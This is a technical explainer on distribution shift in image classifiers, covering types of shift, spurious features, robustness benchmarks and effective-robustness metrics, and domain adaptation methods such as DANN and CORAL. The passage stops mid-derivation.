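# Making vision models robust to distribution shift, and whether robustness makes their decisions explainable

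## What is distribution shift, and why do vision models fail under it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a vision model learned from and the images it receives in use. It can occur when a hospital uses a tumour detector trained on another hospital's tissue slides, because the two laboratories may prepare and scan slides differently. Accuracy often falls under shift, sometimes badly, and the model's ordinary test scores may not predict the drop. To try to prevent it, researchers adapt the model to the new images, vary the training images artificially (data augmentation), or start from a model that has already learned from a large collection of unlabelled images (self-supervised pretraining). A model that keeps its accuracy under shift is robust, but its decisions may not be easier to explain. That depends partly on which image features the model uses to reach correct answers.

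An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a class y, usually with a score for every class. Its developers collect n labelled images and adjust the numbers inside f, its weights, to lower the average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how wrong the answer is on one image. Statisticians treat the labelled images as samples from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which assigns a probability to each pairing of image and label. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains, the average over the training set stands in for the average over that whole distribution, which nobody can collect. It says nothing about any other distribution. The usual test does not help here, because developers split their data at random and so test on images from the same P(X,Y). The source of the training images is the reference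 distribution; a different source, on which someone later tests or uses the model, is the shifted distribution.

### What can change in P(X,Y)

The joint distribution factors as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given an image, P(Y|X), stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons, where a cat should still be labeled a cat. In medicine, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as common causes.

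Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of the classes, while the appearance of each class stays the same. Suppose a skin lesion has an appearance nine times as common among melanomas as among benign moles. In a specialist clinic where half the lesions are melanomas, the probability that this one is malignant is 90%. In a general practice where 2% are melanomas, it is about 16%. A model that still gives the clinic's probabilities in the general practice will flag far too many benign moles as melanomas. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore calls for developers to recalibrate a model after such a change, and warns that the accuracy metric also depends on how common the disease is.

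Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean. For example, dermatologists sort lesions by eye into "benign", "suspicious" and "malignant". If a second clinic uses a lower threshold for "suspicious", the same photograph can be correctly labelled "benign" at the first clinic and "suspicious" at the second. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest type of shift for any learning method, because the learning procedure has no access to what changed.

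Which assumption is reasonable depends on where the labels come from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have changed if someone had edited the image first. A biopsy result would be the same. In that case the disease causes the lesion's appearance, and a change in how common the disease is looks like label shift. If a radiologist draws a tumour outline over the scan, editing the scan would change the outline, so the image causes the label and covariate shift is the more natural assumption. Real cases mix these types of shift. In one of the paper's examples, developers train on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients and deploy on ordinary clinical scanners, which changes the image quality, the look of the brains and the proportions of tumour types all at once.

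Every technique for robustness has to assume that something stays fixed when the distribution shifts. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example, in which the images stay the same but every label "cat" becomes "dog". Unlabelled images from the new distribution would be indistinguishable from the old ones, so no method could use them to detect the change, let alone correct it.

### New kinds of image, or familiar ones in new proportions

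Shifts can also be classified, independently of these types, as in-support or out-of-support, and this distinction matters more for what follows. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) call a shift in-support if any image from the shifted distribution could reasonably have appeared in the reference distribution too, so that only the frequencies differ. A shift is out-of-support if it brings images that could not reasonably have appeared there, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to work at night. They use this distinction to prove a theorem about what pretraining can change for a simple model.

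The two failures have different causes. At night the model has to extrapolate, and its training data didn't constrain how. In the in-support case the training data covered every kind of image, but in proportions that rewarded the wrong rule. The classical remedy for covariate shift, reweighting the training data, applies only to the in-support case. If p(x) is the probability of an image in the shifted distribution and q(x) its probability in the reference distribution, developers can give each training image the weight p(x)/q(x), so that the weighted training set approximates the shifted distribution. For a night photograph q(x) is zero and the weight is infinite, because the training set has no night images to reweight.

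Other papers make much the same distinction under other names. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test datasets, describes data as a mixture of domains, Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of images from domain d (one hospital, say, or one wildlife camera) and q_d is that domain's share. Either the test domains are absent from training, or they all appear in training and only the shares q_d differ, which is subpopulation shift. The division is not always clean, because a domain may be present in training but very rare, and satellite images can come from regions in the training data but from a year that is not. *OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift, and reports that most algorithms do not perform equally well on both.

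A developer can't tell from the label "covariate shift" alone whether the training data covers the new inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat covariate shift as typically in-support, meaning that it does, but the textbook's example of a shift from photographs to cartoons clearly introduces inputs that the training data doesn't cover.

### Cats indoors, dogs outdoors

Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the in-support failure with a classifier for cats and dogs. In the reference distribution, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. In the shifted distribution, the pattern is reversed. A rule that uses only the background, answering "cat" for indoors and "dog" for outdoors, is therefore 90% accurate on the reference distribution and 10% accurate on the shifted one.

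| Kind of image | Share in training | Share after reversal | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 45% | 5% | right |
| Cat outdoors | 5% | 45% | wrong |
| Dog indoors | 5% | 45% | wrong |
| Dog outdoors | 45% | 5% | right |

The rule scores 90% on the training distribution and on any test set from the same source, but 10% after the reversal. The rule uses only the background, and the reversal lowers the probability of "cat" given an indoor background from 90% to 10%. All four kinds of image appeared in training, and P(Y|X) is unchanged, since an image of a cat on a lawn is labeled "cat" in both distributions.

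The background here is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. Many authors call such a feature a "shortcut". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats the two terms as largely synonymous, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model learns easily.

In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) produced a failure of this kind with real photographs sorted by context. The training set held 400 images, with the cats on sofas and beds, and the test set was 129 pictures of dogs with shelves. Liang and Zou changed only the contexts of the training dogs, from ones close to the shelf scenes to ones far from them. Accuracy under ordinary training fell from 84.4% to 24.0%. Every test image showed a dog, so the model trained on the most distant contexts labeled about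 three-quarters of the dogs as cats. That is much worse than guessing, probably because the model had learned to treat household furniture as evidence for "cat".

Training can settle on the background even when the animal is in plain view, partly because average loss rewards it. If the animal's visible features alone gave only 85% accuracy, the background rule would do better, since it fails on just a tenth of the images. But a spurious feature can win even against a more accurate one if it is easier to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small artificial problem in which the true signal lies in a combination of two inputs and the spurious feature is simpler. It proves that the spurious feature competes with the signal during training and eventually suppresses it. Photographs are messier than this artificial problem, but the result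 fits what people have seen in practice.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes several such cases. Networks that recognise cows on grass fail to recognise them on a beach. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The misleading feature can also be part of the object itself. Standard networks rely on texture and neglect shape, so they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "elephant".

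Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer predicted shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels are each enough to do the original task, so it is impossible to tell from similar data which of them the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues also doubted that larger datasets would solve the problem, since large collections have systematic biases of their own.

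### The models, and how developers reuse them

The stars-and-moons network connected every pixel to every unit of its first layer, so it could use a shape's location to classify it. A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole image with the same weights everywhere, so it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the location shortcut. ResNet-50 is a common convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from all the others. In the name ViT-B/32, the 32 is the patch width in pixels.

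Both kinds of network convert an image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called a feature representation. A simple final layer then computes the class scores from it. Developers usually reuse a model already trained on a large dataset instead of learning a new representation for each task. Linear probing trains only a new final layer on the labelled images and leaves the representation unchanged. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights.

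Zero-shot classification requires no labelled examples for the task. The best-known model for it is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation*). Training moved each image's representation closer to that of its own text and further from those of other texts. To classify an image, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP returns the class whose description has the representation closest to the image's.

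### What each family of methods may use

Robustness methods differ first in whether they can use images from the new domain. Domain adaptation adjusts the model using such images, usually without labels. Domain generalisation trains the model on one or more labelled domains to work on domains its developers have never seen. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds that adaptation assumes some overlap between the old and new images, whereas generalisation treats the new distribution as entirely unknown. For example, a firm can use adaptation if it is about to install cameras at one particular site, but needs generalisation if it sells them to any customer.

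| Approach | Material beyond the labelled training images |
|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled images from the target domain, before deployment |
| Test-time adaptation | The unlabelled images that arrive in use |
| Data augmentation | Altered copies of the training images |
| Pretraining | A large outside dataset, with or without labels |

Augmentation and pretraining need no target images, so they can be used for generalisation as well as adaptation. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that existing generalisation methods for object detection rely on augmentation and on varying image style. In semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) describe a move towards large pretrained models in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*. This move complicates the definition of generalisation, because a large enough pretraining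 dataset may already contain the supposedly unseen domain.

The available data also limits which shifts a method can detect. In the cat and dog example, half the images are indoors and half show cats, both before and after the reversal. Comparing those shares in new unlabelled photographs would therefore reveal no change, and the background rule would still answer "cat" half the time. Augmentation could break the link between animal and background, for instance by pasting the animals onto other backgrounds, but only if the developer suspects the background. Castro and colleagues point out that augmentation, unlike unlabelled data, supplies new pairs of image and label. The developer has to vouch that the label still holds after the image is changed.

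Robustness to distribution shift also differs from adversarial robustness, which is resistance to small changes, often invisible to people, chosen to cause an error. Robustness to shift is measured by the average loss on images from another source, which nobody picked to defeat this particular model. An adversarial test searches, for each image x, for the alteration δ within a small limit ε that maximises the loss ℓ(f(x + δ), y). The night photograph differs from the daytime one in nearly every pixel, so it lies far outside any such limit. Success on one test is weak evidence about the other. Robustness may also fail to carry over between shifts that nobody designed as attacks. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand blur and noise but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently harmed it on satellite images.

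## How is robustness to distribution shift measured?

Researchers measure robustness by scoring a model on two sets of labelled images, one from the reference distribution and one from a shifted distribution. The drop between the two scores is hard to interpret. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model A that falls from 80% to 75% and a model B that falls from 90% to 76%. Model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. To compare them fairly, we need to know how accurate a model is expected to be on the shifted images, given its accuracy on the reference images.

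### The test sets

Much of this work starts from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million for training. Several groups have built shifted test sets that reuse some or all of these classes, so researchers can test a model trained on ImageNet on them without further training.

| Test set | ImageNet classes covered | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | New photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's own collection procedure |
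| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | Sketches from web searches |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
| ObjectNet | 113 | Household objects in varied rooms, poses and camera angles |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | ImageNet's test photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or compression |

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. It is the only synthetic set in the table; the others use images that nobody altered for the test. Many web photographs are blurred or heavily compressed, so models trained on web-scale data already see some of these corruptions during training. This is one reason researchers later built LAION-C, which uses stranger distortions, to test such models.

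ImageNet-V2 looks like the mildest shift of the six because it was designed to reproduce the original test set, but models still lose accuracy on it. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets, so wrong labels or harder pictures probably don't explain the drop. When a test set covers fewer classes, Taori and colleagues compute the reference accuracy on the same classes, because choosing among 113 answers is easier than choosing among 1,000.

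WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, collects ten datasets from practical applications. One of them, iWildCam, contains photographs from 323 camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal moves past. The model has to name the species or recognise that the frame is empty, choosing among 182 classes. It trains on images from 243 cameras, and the shifted test set comes from 48 others. Each camera has its own background, lighting and mix of species, so a model can learn to associate a clearing with the animal that often visits it. Because most species are rare, Koh and colleagues score models by macro F1. For each species, this measure combines the share of the model's detections that are right with the share of the animals that it finds. It then averages the scores, giving every species equal weight.

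Camelyon17 consists of small square patches from slides of lymph-node tissue, and the model decides whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals, which differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Developers train the model on patches from three hospitals, use a fourth hospital to choose among versions of the model, and test on the fifth. They compute the reference score on other patches from the three training hospitals.

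### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For the 78 models with ordinary training, they plotted accuracy on a shifted test set against reference accuracy. The points fell close to a straight line, with an r² of 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, where 1 is a perfect fit. Miller and colleagues reported the same pattern on several other benchmarks in 2021 and called it "accuracy on the line", according to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022).

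The line is straight only after a transform. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and going from 98% to 99% halves the errors while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. Miller and colleagues used the probit transform. The probit of an accuracy a, written Φ⁻¹(a), is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction a of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2 for about 98%, so those two steps count as equally large. Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale in a similar way. With the probit, the line is

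Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = w · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b,

and researchers fit w and b to a set of ordinary models. Effective robustness is the distance of a model f from the prediction, in ordinary percentage points:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_reference(f)),

where β converts a reference accuracy into the shifted accuracy that the line predicts.

As an invented example, a line might have w = 0.9 and b = −0.6. For a model with 80% reference accuracy, the probit of that accuracy is 0.84. The line therefore predicts a probit of 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.6, or about 0.16, which corresponds to 56% accuracy on the shifted images. If the model scores 65% on those images, its effective robustness is about 9 points. For a model with 90% reference accuracy, the line predicts 71%, so the same score would mean an effective robustness of about −6 points.

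A high ρ doesn't guarantee that a method is useful, because a method can raise ρ by lowering reference accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method. Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. In one of their tests, a model had to classify the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Models with adversarial training averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, yet the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. They had lost so much reference accuracy that the line predicted very low accuracy on the shifted frames.

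Most of the robustness methods in this 2020 collection left models on or near the line for natural shifts. Training on much larger datasets was the main exception, but its gains were small and inconsistent. When Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, both accuracies fell, but the models stayed on the line.

Robustness to synthetic corruptions only weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A gain on ImageNet-C alone is therefore little evidence that a model will do better on new photographs.

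Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't follow a single linear trend with accuracy on ImageNet. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The trend bends because ImageNet-A contains only images that one network misclassified, and a somewhat better network doesn't make all the same mistakes. Rapid progress on ImageNet-A is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

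Fitting the line also requires labels for the shifted images, which a hospital installing a new system may not have. Baek and colleagues found that agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, can partly substitute for labels. Agreement on shifted images is also linearly related to agreement on reference images, and measuring it requires no labels, so developers can use it to check whether accuracy is likely to follow a line too.

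### When the line slopes the wrong way

A positive slope means that a developer who improves reference accuracy can expect shifted accuracy to improve too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced a negative slope by combining wrong labels with spurious features. In one experiment, they labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below five and coloured them so that colour partly predicted the label. They flipped a share of the labels at random and trained small networks until the networks fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Reference and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were flipped, but when many were flipped, networks with higher reference accuracy had lower shifted accuracy.

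Sanyal and colleagues then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which geographic region partly predicted the label. With a label-noise probability of 0.5, the slope was negative among networks that had memorised all the training labels. It was positive without label noise and also, though the relationship was weaker, among networks that hadn't completely fitted the noisy data, for example because training stopped early. Neither spurious features alone nor label noise alone reversed the slope in these experiments.

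Their explanation concerns nuisance features, which have no bearing on the correct class. A model can't fit a wrong label using the features that determine the right one, so it gives weight to nuisance features instead. For a linear classifier that uses k of them, suppose each weight has a size between τ and M, and the shift pushes these features against the weights with an average strength of at least γ. Together the pushes lower the classifier's score by at least kτγ on average. If C is the highest score that the classifier gives any image in the positive class, and C is below kτγ, then a correctly classified image from that class becomes an error with a probability of at least

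1 − exp(−(kτγ − C)² / (2kσ²M²)),

where σ limits the random variation in the shift. Each weight can be small, but the risk grows with k. More training data didn't help in their simulations of this linear case. At a fixed rate of label noise, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise, and reference accuracy rose while shifted accuracy fell. The satellite experiment used far more label noise than a carefully checked dataset would contain, so it establishes that the reversal can happen with real images and leaves open how often it does.

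### Models with different training data

Effective robustness also assumes that the reference test set has a similar distribution to the model's training data. This was reasonable when nearly every model was trained on ImageNet. CLIP was trained on different data, and its measured effective robustness was very large in early evaluations that used ImageNet as the reference.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed how much effective robustness depends on the choice of reference test. It compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million image-text pairs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line and so looked more robust. Shi and colleagues then made a reference test from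 held-out YFCC images, which they labelled by matching captions to ImageNet class names. On that reference, the ImageNet models looked more robust. In both cases, the models that looked more robust had not trained on the reference distribution. They score lower on the reference test, so the line predicts lower accuracy on the shifted test, and their actual accuracy exceeds that prediction.

Shi and colleagues proposed using one reference test for each training source. With two accuracies x and y, the prediction becomes

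logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

which is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is again the observed shifted accuracy minus the prediction.

| Training data of the CLIP models | Average effective robustness, ImageNet as only reference | Average, two references |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| LAION | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |

LAION is a large public collection of image-text pairs from the web, of which these models used 15 million. For the comparison with LAION, r² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.22 with a line to 0.98 with a plane. A plane always fits at least as well as a line because it has an extra parameter, but that can hardly account for such a large improvement. The plane also worked fairly well for models that were not used to fit it. Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION had an apparent effective robustness of 39 points on ImageNet-Sketch,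 which fell to −1 with two references. On ImageNet-R, however, 7 of 40 points remained.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers. Their finding suggests that CLIP's accuracy on sketches comes more from its training data than from a general ability to withstand shift. A user who needs to classify sketches should still prefer the more accurate model. The method is seriously limited in practice because it requires knowing what every model was trained on, and OpenAI hasn't released the data behind the original CLIP. Very large datasets may also contain images much like those in the "shifted" test sets, a problem called domain contamination.

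### Can these test sets reveal reliance on spurious features?

A strong line, with shifted accuracy rising alongside reference accuracy, may mean that spurious features do little harm, or that the test sets lack shifts that would expose the harm. In the earlier example of cats indoors and dogs outdoors, models that relied more on the background would do better on the reference images and worse after the reversal, so the line would slope downwards. If cats in the new images were still mostly indoors, the background would keep helping and the test would not reveal the problem.

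Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) formalise this reasoning in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They then audited datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, and most still showed accuracy on the line. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with standardising the comparison of 14 algorithms. A good benchmark should catch cases like the one in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), where a model detected collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. The model could miss patients who haven't yet been treated, and a second hospital's test set wouldn't reveal this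 if most of its positive scans also contained tubes.

Averages can hide such cases even when the test set contains them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several hundred to several thousand models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of images on which models with higher reference accuracy did worse. On a chest X-ray test set of 71,433 images, the correlation between reference and shifted accuracy was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 of those images it was −0.60. For Camelyon17 they held out two hospitals, and subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about 27% of the images from one and 41% from the other. In PACS, which tests whether models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons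 can classify sketches, such subsets made up only 6% of the images.

A search designed to find negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The negative correlation also held, though its strength differed, when the two groups had entirely different architectures. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The evidence that spurious features are the cause is less direct. In the X-ray subset, 68% of the images were labeled with miscellaneous pleural conditions, modestly more than the 61% in the full set. For other datasets, the researchers used language models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

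Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a correlation which still helps on average in a new hospital can make predictions worse for some patients there. They acknowledge the view that such a correlation isn't spurious in that hospital, but because the average hides the worse predictions, they recommend that developers report accuracy on the affected subsets of patients alongside the overall score.

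## How do models adapt to unlabelled images from a new environment?

A hospital that installs a tumour detector usually has thousands of slides of its own but no labels for them. Unsupervised domain adaptation combines these images with the labelled ones from the original training set. Researchers call the original domain the source and the new one the target. Several of the failures below occur when a method's assumptions about the missing labels are wrong.

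### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error of a two-class classifier. Apart from a term for the finite number of images, the limit is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

Here h is one classifier from a class H, such as all networks of a given design, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates in the source and target domains. Ordinary training lowers only the source error term, ε_S(h).

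Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of images in the source domain and some share in the target domain. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between these two shares for any pair in H. Measuring a pair's disagreement requires no labels.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, and the source labels are a poor guide to the target. Measuring λ would require target labels, so adaptation methods assume it is small.

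The earlier example of cats indoors and dogs outdoors shows how the terms combine. Suppose H contains the background rule and a rule that always recognises the animal. They disagree on 10% of the images in the source and on 90% after the reversal, a gap of 80 points. The animal rule makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero. If no other pair in H has a larger gap, the bound for the background rule is 10 + 80 + 0 = 90%, which equals its error after the reversal. The bound for the animal rule is 80% although its real error is zero, so a high bound doesn't mean that a classifier will fail.

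To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier whose source and target errors add up to λ. On target images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½·d(S, T) higher on target images than on source images, and on source images they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½·d(S, T) plus λ.

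The term left out above makes the bound useless as a guarantee for real networks. With m unlabelled images from each domain, it is

4·√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With a million images, δ = 0.05 and a v of only 1,000, this term already comes to about 68 points, and large networks have a far higher v. The bound has mattered more as a recipe. Since nobody can lower λ by looking at unlabelled images, developers try to lower the source error and the divergence together.

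### Making the domains indistinguishable

Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate a simpler divergence, defined using single classifiers instead of pairs. Their method marks every source image 0 and every target image 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it makes no mistakes.

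Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built this test into the training of the network itself. Their domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, has a feature extractor, a label predictor that computes the class from the features, and a domain classifier that computes from the same features whether the image came from the source or the target. The name refers to the opposing goals of the extractor and the domain classifier, and has nothing to do with adversarial attacks. The loss is

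E = (1/n) Σ_source ℓ_y − α·[(1/n) Σ_source ℓ_d + (1/n′) Σ_target ℓ_d],

where ℓ_y is the loss on the class label, ℓ_d is the loss on the domain label, n and n′ are the numbers of source and target images, and α sets the weight of the domain part. One training step works as follows:

1. The network computes features for a batch of 128 images, half from each domain.
2. It computes the class loss on the source half and the domain loss on the whole batch.
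3. The label predictor's weights change so as to lower the class loss.
4. The domain classifier's weights change so as to lower the domain loss.
5. The feature extractor's weights change so as to lower the class loss and raise the domain loss.

Only the last step differs from ordinary training. It needs a gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) had introduced, between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged, but on the way back it reverses the sign of the gradient. If θ is the extractor's weights and μ the step size, the update becomes

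θ ← θ − μ·(∂L_y/∂θ − α·∂L_d/∂θ),

where L_y and L_d are the average class and domain losses. Without the minus sign before α, training would make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues raised α gradually, as 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point, so the domain classifier has little influence while its output is still mostly noise.

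Their image experiments began with small pictures of digits and road signs. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M contains the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs.

| Source → target | No adaptation | DANN | Training on labelled target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
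| Computer-generated numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Computer-generated road signs → real signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

DANN brought no improvement in the opposite direction from the third row, from MNIST to SVHN. Adaptation was most necessary for this pair, as the unadapted model was right on about 25% of the images. Ganin and colleagues noticed that the features of the two domains were strongly separated in a model trained on MNIST but much more mixed in one trained on SVHN, which has more varied images.

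A developer also has to choose α and other settings without target labels. For their smaller networks, Ganin and colleagues used the adapted model to label the target images, then trained a second model in the reverse direction, from these images back to the source. They scored each choice of settings by the second model's accuracy on held-out source images, which do have labels. This took too much computation for the larger image networks, so they used the fixed schedule for those.

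Correlation alignment, or CORAL, matches the domains without a domain classifier. The original version, in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015), is a single calculation on fixed features. It first removes the correlations among the source features and then gives them the correlations of the target features. If C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together, every source feature vector x (measured from its mean) becomes

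x′ = C_T^(1/2) · C_S^(−1/2) · x,

and the covariance of x′ is C_T. Developers then train a classifier on the converted source features and their labels.

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, instead made the difference between the covariance matrices part of the training loss:

ℓ_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4k²),

where k is the number of features and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 in both domains, with a covariance of 0.8 in the source and 0 in the target. The squared entries add up to 1.28, and the loss is 1.28/16 = 0.08. On its own, this loss would be zero if the network mapped every image to the same point, so training minimises it together with the class loss.

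Sun and Saenko tested the method on Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of object pictured in three domains (Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam). They used a network pretrained on ImageNet and tested all six pairs of source and target. Average accuracy was 70.1% without adaptation, 70.4% with the original CORAL and 72.1% with Deep CORAL. From Amazon to webcam, one of the larger shifts, Deep CORAL raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.4%. On the same pair, Ganin and colleagues reported an increase from 64.2% to 73.0% for DANN, though from a different baseline. CORAL is easier to train, but *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that it captures only second-order statistics. Two domains can have identical covariances but differ in the shape of their clusters. They can even have different averages, because the covariance calculation subtracts the mean.

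### Training on the model's own labels

Self-training adapts a model without comparing the domains. Developers train the model on the labelled source images and use it to classify the target images. They add the images whose predicted class has a probability above a threshold to the training set, using the predictions as labels (called pseudo-labels), then retrain the model and repeat. As the model improves on the target, more images pass the threshold.

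*Asymmetric Tri-training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) used three classifiers on shared features to make the pseudo-labels more reliable. A target image entered the training set only if two of the classifiers predicted the same class for it, at least one of them with high confidence. The third classifier trained only on these pseudo-labelled images, so it could learn features specific to the target. In adapting from MNIST to SVHN, where DANN had brought no improvement, this method reached about 53% accuracy.

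Self-training depends on the model's confident answers being mostly right. Random mistakes do limited damage because the correct pseudo-labels outnumber them, but systematic mistakes are more harmful. A model that takes a sofa as evidence for "cat" may label a dog on a sofa "cat" with enough confidence to pass the threshold, and the next round of training then strengthens the association. FixMatch, a later method, takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. This encourages stable answers, but they can still be wrong.

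### When alignment raises the error

DANN and CORAL both rely on the assumption that making the features of the two domains more alike will bring images of the same class together. That can't be fully true if the class proportions differ between the domains.

Suppose half the source images show cats and the rest show dogs, but 90% of the target images show cats. Let r be the share of images that the model labels "cat". If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, r must also be the same in both, because the label predictor receives nothing except the features. In a domain where the true share of cats is π, the model must mislabel at least |r − π| of the images, since otherwise the totals couldn't differ by that much. Therefore

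ε_S + ε_T ≥ |r − 0.5| + |r − 0.9| ≥ 0.4.

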